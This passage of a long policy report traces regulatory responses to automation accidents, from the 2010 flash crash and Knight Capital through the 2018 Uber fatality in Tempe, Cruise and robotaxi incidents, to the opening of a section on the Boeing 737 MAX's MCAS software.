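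Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, four days after the crash. The exchanges and FINRA then proposed new rules. The SEC took comments for a little over two weeks and approved the rules on 10 June, 35 days after the crash (SEC 2010). If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The rules began as a pilot that would expire in December.

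In September the SEC extended the pauses to stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds. It also approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades, so that investors would know in advance which trades would stand. In November it banned stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the going price. By August 2011 the pauses covered nearly all listed stocks.

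One reason for the speed is that US exchanges write many of their own rules and the SEC only has to approve them, which is quicker than ordinary rulemaking. Another is that there was little opposition. A trading pause gives people time to look at a price, but it does not regulate how trading firms design, test or supervise their software.

### Limit up-limit down

The pauses had a flaw, which was that a bad trade had to happen before they took effect. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which started in April 2013 and prevents trades outside a moving price band. As Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* explains, the band lies a fixed percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes:

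lower limit = R × (1 − p)

upper limit = R × (1 + p)

Here R is the average price, and p is 5 percent for heavily traded stocks and 10 percent for most others. The bands are wider for very cheap stocks and for some stocks near the close of trading.

A heavily traded stock with an average price of $40 has a band from $38 to $42, so no exchange may execute a trade in it at $37.99. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to accept the offers at that price. If they don't, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. A less heavily traded stock at the same price would have a band from $36 to $44.

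The band moves with the average price, so if trading a little below $40 brings the average down to $39.40, the new band runs from $37.43 to $41.37. Under this rule, the $40 stock that sold for a penny in 2010 could not have fallen that far in one step. A stock can still lose half its value in a day, but only in steps that give human traders time to notice.

The system had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes of opening after a sharp drop in Chinese shares. Limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times, in 471 different stocks and funds. There was no repeat of the penny trades, but the pauses made exchange-traded funds harder to price. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares inside it because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When many of those shares had not opened, or had paused,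 traders could not tell what a fund was worth and stopped making these trades. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its lowest point, while the index fell only about 5 percent. The bands at that time were twice as wide in the first minutes of the day, and each restart set a new band from a lower price, so a fund could fall a long way through a series of pauses.

The exchanges responded by changing how stocks reopen after a pause, and later removed the double-width bands in the morning. The SEC made the limit up-limit down system permanent in 2019. Along with that system, it had approved lower thresholds for halting the whole market, starting at a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. The new thresholds triggered four trading halts in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

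### What was already on the agenda

Several other measures linked to the flash crash began before it. In July 2009 Senator Charles Schumer complained about "flash orders", which let some traders see an order a fraction of a second before the rest of the market. The SEC proposed a ban that September, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. In January 2010, some months after Senator Kaufman requested a broad review, the agency published a paper asking for views on high-frequency trading and other features of the modern market. Comments closed on 21 April, 15 days before the crash. The Historical Society describes little urgency at the time and less discussion than officials had hoped for.

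The most important of the older proposals was the market access rule, also proposed in January 2010. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The rule required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded a credit limit or looked like mistakes, including those from a malfunctioning computer. Schapiro told Congress after the crash that she expected action by the summer. The SEC adopted the rule in November, 181 days after the crash. The crash may have helped the rule pass, but it did not pass ahead of schedule.

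The SEC had also proposed large-trader reporting before the crash, in April 2010, a few weeks earlier, and it adopted the rule in July 2011. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register and receives an identification number, which lets the SEC request that trader's records from brokers. PRIA's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* gives the same thresholds in 2026. The SEC never adopted the ban on flash orders, even though the crash had made the word "flash" widely known in finance.

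Congress passed no statute on automated trading because of the flash crash. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform of the period, became law 76 days after the crash, but it was a response to the banking crisis of 2008, and the House had passed its version in December 2009. Prosecutors later based one of their charges against Sarao on the act's ban on spoofing.

The crash itself led mostly to limits on prices, with clearer rules for cancelling trades, at least in the first two years. In the May testimony, Schapiro had raised the more ambitious idea of giving the fastest traders duties like those that exchange specialists once had, such as a duty to keep buying in a falling market. SEC staff were still considering this in September 2010, but little came of it beyond the ban on stub quotes. An advisory committee to the two agencies published its recommendations on 18 February 2011,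 as listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. These included making traders who cancel huge numbers of orders pay more of the cost, but no general charge of that kind followed in the United States.

### Knight Capital and the exchanges' computers

A second accident occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers. That server still had an old function, unused for years, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. In 45 minutes Knight's computers made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, needed a rescue from outside investors within days and merged with a rival the following year.

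The Knight case is a clearer example of an automation accident than the flash crash, though it mainly hurt the firm itself. It also shows the limits of the market access rule, because brokers had been required to comply for about a year and Knight's checks still did not stop the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the rule.

Knight's loss also gave the SEC a reason to replace the voluntary guidelines on computer reliability that it had asked exchanges to follow since around 1990. Exchanges had also botched two initial public offerings in 2012. In March 2013 the SEC proposed a binding rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), and it adopted the rule in November 2014. Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures to the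 SEC.

The rule does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to the software that ruined Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it dropped the proposal in June 2025. FINRA closed a small part of the gap in 2017, when it began requiring the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at its member firms to pass a qualifying exam and register.

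### Regulation Automated Trading

Regulators made their most ambitious proposal for the futures market, where the crash had started, but achieved the least there. In 2012 the CFTC required futures exchanges to have controls such as trading pauses, which CME Group already had. The agency asked for views on wider safeguards in September 2013, and on 24 November 2015 its three commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading.

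The proposal came close to what someone predicting sweeping regulation might have expected after the crash. Firms that traded for themselves by algorithm through a direct electronic connection to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC. The agency wanted automatic checks on orders at the trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, and the exchange. Firms would have had to test their algorithms before use, monitor them while they ran, and be able to shut them off.

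They would also have had to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. Officials who want to know why an algorithm flooded a market with orders can learn a lot from its code. But a trading firm's business depends on its code, and a leak could destroy the code's value overnight. Earlier in 2015, the government had disclosed that hackers had taken the records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office, which gave firms reason to doubt that it could keep their code safe.

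J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commission's one Republican, had voted to put the proposal out for comment but strongly opposed letting officials obtain source code without a subpoena. On 4 November 2016, four days before the presidential election, the two Democrats outvoted him to issue a softer version. It would cover only firms averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day, which cut the CFTC's estimate of the number affected from about 420 to about 120. To get source code, officials would need a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. Giancarlo still objected that the special request would let the agency avoid the protections of a subpoena. President Trump put him in charge of the CFTC in January 2017, and the proposal went no further.

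On 25 June 2020, ten years and seven weeks after the flash crash, the CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation Automated Trading by three votes to two, with both Democrats opposed. That December it adopted three "risk principles" instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, must check all electronic orders before they trade, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles are binding on the exchanges, but they don't require trading firms to register and don't address source code.

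The majority had a respectable case, because exchanges and trading firms had improved their controls since 2010 and detailed technical rules go out of date. But exchanges earn fees from the firms they are supposed to police, and a broad principle lets them decide how strict to be. Delay probably hurt the proposal as much as either of the majority's arguments did. By the time a full proposal existed, more than five years had passed since the crash, and the commission was one election away from a different majority. The source code provision was also easy for opponents to attack.

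### Germany and the European Union

European legislators passed many of the rules that the CFTC could not. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act came into force on 15 May 2013, three years after the American crash. It required high-frequency traders to obtain a licence from the financial regulator, keep controls on their systems and label orders generated by algorithms. Exchanges had to charge traders who sent excessive numbers of orders, a measure similar to what the American advisory committee had suggested in 2011. The regulator could also demand information about a firm's algorithms.

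The European Union wrote similar duties into MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since 3 January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must notify regulators, test their systems and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators can ask for a description of a firm's strategies and risk limits. High-frequency firms need authorisation and must keep detailed records of their orders.

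Both laws count as sweeping by the definition used here, since they govern a whole industry's use of automation. The flash crash's contribution to them is less certain. The EU already had to review its older markets law, and the banking crisis had given it much more to address than trading algorithms. Still, the comparison suggests that registration and testing were politically possible. European regulators asked for descriptions of algorithms, while the CFTC initially asked for the code itself, and that demand may have lost the American proposal a good deal of support.

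### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Staff at the two agencies took almost five months to publish their main findings, partly because no single record of trading existed. They had to combine data from many exchanges and brokers, and there were more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m. alone on the day of the crash. SEC staff had been working since the summer of 2009 on a database that would follow every order from arrival to execution or cancellation. Schapiro told Congress it would give the agency real-time access to most of the data needed to reconstruct such a crash.

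The SEC proposed this Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the crash. It adopted the founding rule, Rule 613, in July 2012 but dropped real-time reporting, so firms need only report by the next morning. The exchanges then had to write a detailed plan, which the SEC approved on 15 November 2016 (Federal Register, 2026). Brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash.

By then the dispute was about money and privacy. The operators' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, according to the SEC. In February 2025 the agency exempted firms from reporting investors' personal details, which WatersTechnology's *The CAT declawed as Citadel's case reaches end game* treats as a serious loss of power for the database. In July, in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association, a federal appeals court struck down the funding model the SEC had approved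 in 2023. The main reason, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, was that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers.

That September, the SEC let the operators scale back some requirements to save money (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025). In February 2026 it refused to act immediately on a request from Citadel to stop the operators spending money they had collected under the old funding model (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026). On 16 March it approved a replacement, under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker will each pay a third of the charge on a trade for two years (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, 2026).

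Even that may not last its two years. In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of all its audit trails, for reasons including civil liberties, cybersecurity and cost. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to rescind Rule 613 (Newsroom America) and run the database itself. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the agency would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, funded by Congress instead of industry fees, and would collect substantially the same trading data. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, supports the plan (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

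The proposal would keep the audit trail database but no longer require the industry to build and pay for it. Whether this would save the database or weaken it further depends largely on future budgets, because Congress could underfund it without voting to abolish it.

### Size and duration of the response

| Measure | First proposed | Adopted | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | May 2010 | June 2010 | Replaced by limit up-limit down |
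| Market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | In force |
| Large-trader reporting | April 2010 | July 2011 | In force, under review |
| Limit up-limit down | April 2011 | 2012 | In force, permanent since 2019 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | May 2010, in preparation since 2009 | July 2012 | Weakened, founding rule may go |
| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | November 2014 | In force |
| Regulation Automated Trading | November 2015 | Never | Withdrawn in June 2020 |

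The American response was limited to the financial industry. It barely qualifies as sweeping, because the market access rule and Regulation SCI, both still in force, govern how brokers and exchanges across the whole stock market use computers. The case is weaker if the crash is credited only with what it added. The market access rule had already been proposed, the Knight Capital failure did at least as much as the crash to bring about Regulation SCI, and limit up-limit down applies to every order, whether a person or a program sent it.

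The response consisted of agency and exchange rules, with no federal statute. The first binding measure came 35 days after the crash, and the first broad rule on firms' own automated trading came after 181 days. Some of the measures were already on the agenda before the crash, including two of the most far-reaching, the audit trail and the market access rule. The response fell far short of one on par with 9/11 and was closer to the safeguards that Sean Mead predicted in 2006.

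The regulatory response did better on duration. Sixteen years later, the price limits are permanent and somewhat better designed than the first version, and the market access rule still binds brokers. Regulators have clearly weakened only one of the measures they adopted, the audit trail, which costs the industry far more and collects far more information than the others.

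## The 2018 Uber fatality in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, was the first fatality involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. It led to far less binding regulation than the flash crash eight years earlier, after which regulators made rules for a whole industry even though nobody had died. The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot make rules.

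### What the software detected

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Uber had fitted it with an experimental driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A test operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed.

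The NTSB reconstructed the system's behavior from the car's data and found that it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
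| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The classification may have kept changing because a person walking beside a bicycle doesn't look much like a typical pedestrian or a typical cyclist. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, which in Herzberg's case showed that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

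The design also made little allowance for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross the road only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their speed.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. When the system detected one, it did nothing for a second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". This gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently.

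If the danger remained after the one-second pause, the car braked hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. In Tempe the pause began 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the alert came with 0.2 seconds left, too late to help. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much the late prediction cost. To stop within a distance d, a car travelling at speed v must slow at an average rate of

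a = v² / 2d

At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. It could have stopped in time by slowing at 2.7 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was about 22 metres away and would have had to slow at about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was above Uber's limit of 7 but below the 9 that Tempe police thought the car could manage on that road. Because brakes take a moment to build up force, the car probably could not have stopped in time if it had started braking then, but it could have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

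Zwetsloot and Dafoe slightly oversimplify the crash when they say that engineers had switched off braking that would have prevented it. Although the car detected something in time, it did not recognise the danger soon enough. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving, and the two systems' radars interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

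### How the NTSB divided responsibility

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

Uber had made inattention more likely. It put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then switched to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. People who supervise a machine that almost always works tend to stop paying attention, a well-known problem called automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little about it.

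The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It then listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

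The Tempe crash was still an automation accident, but an official finding that lists the driver's distraction first gives legislators less reason to regulate the software. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" and wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

### What Uber and the states did

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, on 26 March, Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing there. The suspension was the first binding measure, and it applied to one company in one state. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family that month and closed its Arizona test operation in May.

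Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away, and removed the one-second pause. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions after reclassifying it, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020.

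Arizona did not change its rules. Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed an order setting terms for cars with nobody inside, but companies testing with an operator did not have to file anything. The NTSB pointed out in November 2019 that other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, which include Tempe.

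California began accepting applications for driverless tests in April 2018, under rules it had approved before the crash. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The guidance asked companies for a risk plan and either a second operator or extra training if they wanted to test above 25 mph. It was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for permits. A 2022 state law made certification compulsory and also allowed cars with nobody inside.

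### The criminal cases

A local prosecutor decided in March 2019 not to charge Uber, finding "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in a 2019 news story, *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*). Tempe police had recommended a manslaughter charge against Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

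The criminal process took more than five years and ended with one person on probation. It did not establish whether a company can be criminally liable when its software fails to avoid someone. Vasquez's lawyers had argued that she was listening to the show and looking at work messages on another phone, but she pleaded guilty, so no jury ruled on that claim.

### The NTSB's six recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations when it adopted its findings on 19 November 2019. The most important was that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, should require companies to submit a safety report before testing on public roads. NHTSA already invited companies to submit one voluntarily. Sixteen had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. One NTSB investigator compared some of the reports to marketing brochures.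 Board member Jennifer Homendy said of NHTSA's guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, that "they should rename it 'A Vision For Lax Safety'", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate the reports. NHTSA (2020) turned down both requests in a letter the following March, saying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. The lack of agreement was a reasonable objection to setting a minimum standard, because nobody had a good test of whether a car could perceive its surroundings well enough. But companies could still have been made to explain how they keep their operators awake and watching the road, and the objection is weaker there because judging those explanations requires no new science.

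NHTSA asked the NTSB to record its reply as acceptable. The NTSB's web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, lists both recommendations as open with an "unacceptable response". The NTSB made two more recommendations to Arizona, asking the state to review applications before allowing tests. The same page lists those as still awaiting a response more than six years later.

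The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the last two recommendations as closed. The NTSB had asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to review applications, and it closed that recommendation in December 2020. It had also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, and it closed that recommendation in April 2024, more than three years after Uber sold its self-driving unit.

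### Whether the crash blocked a permissive law

At the time of the crash, Congress was considering legislation that would have made it easier to sell self-driving cars. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, AV START, that October. Both would have stopped states from setting their own standards for the cars' design and performance. They would also have raised the number of cars each manufacturer could exempt from federal safety standards, from 2,500 a year to 100,000 in the House bill and 80,000 in the Senate's. The full Senate never voted on AV START, and both bills expired when that Congress ended.

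The timing suggests that Herzberg's death stopped the AV START bill, but does not prove it. Safety groups cited the crash when they campaigned against the bill, and senators who might have agreed to it quietly in February had a well-known reason for caution by April.

But AV START had already stalled before the crash. Its sponsors wanted to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Dianne Feinstein of California had publicly opposed the bill in January. Five Democratic senators wrote to the bill's managers on 14 March, four days before the crash, to ask for stronger safety provisions. The sponsors continued to negotiate after the crash and tried to attach the bill to must-pass legislation as late as December. By then the disputes included whether companies could force injured customers into private arbitration, an issue largely unrelated to the crash.

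Later events also suggest that the crash was not decisive. Eight years afterwards, Congress had still not passed a general law on self-driving cars, and much of the argument was still about whether federal law should override state law. The crash probably hardened some of the opposition to AV START, but the bill would more likely than not have failed anyway.

The failure of the bills was partly a loss for the side that wanted caution. The House bill would have told NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments, and the Senate bill would have required similar reports directly. Neither would have let the government keep a car off the road until it had approved the report, but the reports would have been compulsory, which is what the NTSB asked for in 2019 and NHTSA refused. If the crash did help to stop AV START, it stopped one of the few strict provisions that had a chance of passing,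 along with the permissive ones.

### From voluntary guidance to crash reports

NHTSA had issued voluntary guidance on automated vehicles in September 2016 and September 2017. The third version, issued in October 2018, seven months after the crash, was also voluntary. In late 2020 the agency asked for comments on a possible safety framework. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* cited the Tempe crash as evidence that federal and state agencies had to take a larger role, but the request for comments did not lead to a safety standard.

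On 29 June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, NHTSA finally imposed a binding requirement on the industry. It ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and gave them one day to report the most serious ones. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but need a person to supervise them constantly.

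The order is only weakly connected to Tempe. A different administration issued it after a series of crashes involving Autopilot, and it requires companies to report crashes but sets no rules for how they test or build their vehicles. It still gave NHTSA a way to learn about dangerous software across the industry and to punish companies that concealed it.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some minor ones. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping the order but objects that companies can still redact potentially critical details.

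### Cruise and the cost of withholding information

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

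California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days later. The state's motor vehicle department accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive left in November.

The financial penalties were mostly for withholding information. Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities commission $112,500, then $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports under the 2021 order. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The following month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the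 time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The accident was probably not the only reason, though Cruise had lost a year of business because of it while Waymo expanded.

Cruise faced harsher consequences than Uber even though its victim lived and a human driver had caused the first impact. One explanation is that California could revoke Cruise's permit and the federal government could enforce a reporting order, whereas Uber had not needed to file any application in Arizona. Uber had also co-operated with the NTSB, while Cruise antagonised the officials who could shut it down.

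New rules after the Cruise accident were modest. In September 2024, California passed a law that lets police send a formal notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, starting in July 2026. Previously, officers had nobody to ticket. The law applies to every company operating such cars in the state, so it reaches further than the sanctions on Cruise, but legislators were responding to several years of blocked streets and fire engines as well as to the October accident.

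### Robotaxi incidents in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 driverless services were running in selected cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Waymo was the largest operator and was involved in most of the incidents that drew attention. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, and it recalled its software in December 2025. That month, many of its cars stopped on San Francisco streets when a power cut put out the traffic lights. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

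In March 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to enter a lane the wrong way, and in April one drove into floodwater in Texas. Waymo then recalled about 3,500 vehicles, as ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The new law requires companies to get authorisation before they run driverless services commercially. Texas legislators passed it in 2025, before these incidents, so it was not a reaction to them, although it took effect soon afterwards.

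The clearest legislative reaction came from Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco. In July 2026 he introduced a federal bill that would set standard procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews. The reasons for it included delayed emergency responders and cars driving through construction zones (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Driverless cars had added to traffic jams on 4 July, and city officials were still unhappy about the power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

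None of these incidents killed anyone, but together they may have done more than Herzberg's death to put federal safety rules on the agenda. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, to deal with such mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). One likely reason is that self-driving cars had become more widespread. In 2018 they were a small number of prototypes, and almost 6,300 pedestrians died on US roads that year. Some critics asked why one death deserved so much attention, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) noted. By 2026 a fault in one company's software could block streets across a city.

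### Federal law in late 2026

NHTSA's other proposals in 2026 would mostly make driverless cars easier to build. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for automated driving (Popa 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In July NHTSA's head said it would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering wheel requirement too (Claims Journal 2026, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*). An October proposal on equipment for such vehicles included cyan lights (Carter 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

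A rule on how well the software drives is much further away. The Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, includes one on assessing the performance of automated driving systems with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such a rule would address the problem NHTSA raised in 2020, that there was no agreed way to evaluate these systems. But the first step listed is to ask the public how to assess performance, which NHTSA had already done that year.

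Congress was closer to acting on trucks than on cars. On 22 May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a five-year transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Its section on automated trucks and buses, described in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, with a documented "safety case", that their vehicles drive at least as safely as people do. The bill would also write the crash-reporting requirement into law and count remote supervision of a truck as driving time under the rules on drivers' hours.

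The bill would be a sweeping law by the definition used here if it passed. Congress missed a 30 September deadline and had still not passed it by mid-November. Safety advocates say the bill would weaken truck standards and speed up the release of untested vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. They want Democrats, who won the House in November, to start again. Rick Larsen, the likely new chair of the committee, has refused because there isn't time.

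The bill on passenger cars, a new SELF DRIVE Act, had much less support. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted against it, though she expected an eventual agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Like its 2017 predecessor, the bill would limit what states can regulate. The industry wants such a law, and in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) asked senators that February to include a national framework in the transport bill. A company that operates in many states has good reason to prefer one federal rule, even a fairly demanding one.

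### Size and duration of the response

| Measure | Days after the crash | Who had to comply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's suspension of testing | 8 | Uber | Obsolete, since Uber sold the unit |
| Pennsylvania's testing guidance | About 4 months | Nobody | Replaced by a 2022 law |
| NTSB recommendations | 611 | Nobody | Four of six still open |
| Federal crash-reporting order | 1,199 | The whole industry | In force, weakened in 2025 |
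| Federal statute | None | Nobody | Bills pending |

The response to Tempe was small. The only binding measure that clearly followed from the crash covered one company in one state. The reporting order came more than three years later, had other causes and requires only disclosure. It does apply to the whole industry, so the response could technically count as sweeping if the order were credited to Tempe. Prior agenda is scored "some" because both bills before Congress already included compulsory safety reports, and neither the crash nor the NTSB's recommendation got them adopted.

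Uber never tested in Arizona again after its suspension, but the suspension did not restrict other companies, and within three years Waymo was carrying passengers nearby without a driver. The most lasting changes specific to the crash were probably those Uber made to its own cars and training, but they depended on Uber, which left the business in less than three years.

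## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019

Seven months after Herzberg's death in Tempe, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off the coast of Indonesia in a far deadlier automation accident. Another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later from the same cause. The two crashes led to a worldwide grounding of the plane, a criminal charge against Boeing and the only federal statute that any of the three cases produced.

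### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing's MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017 by amending the older aircraft's certificate. Airlines liked this arrangement because pilots who already flew the 737 would need little new training.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward on the wing. When the nose was high, the engine casings produced extra lift that tended to push it higher. As the aircraft approached a stall, the control column would have become easier to pull back, whereas US rules require it to become harder. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

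On the aircraft that crashed, MCAS worked like this:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of two sensors on the nose.
3. If the angle exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
4. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control column, it stopped.
5. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it checked the same sensor and, if the reading was still too high, started again.

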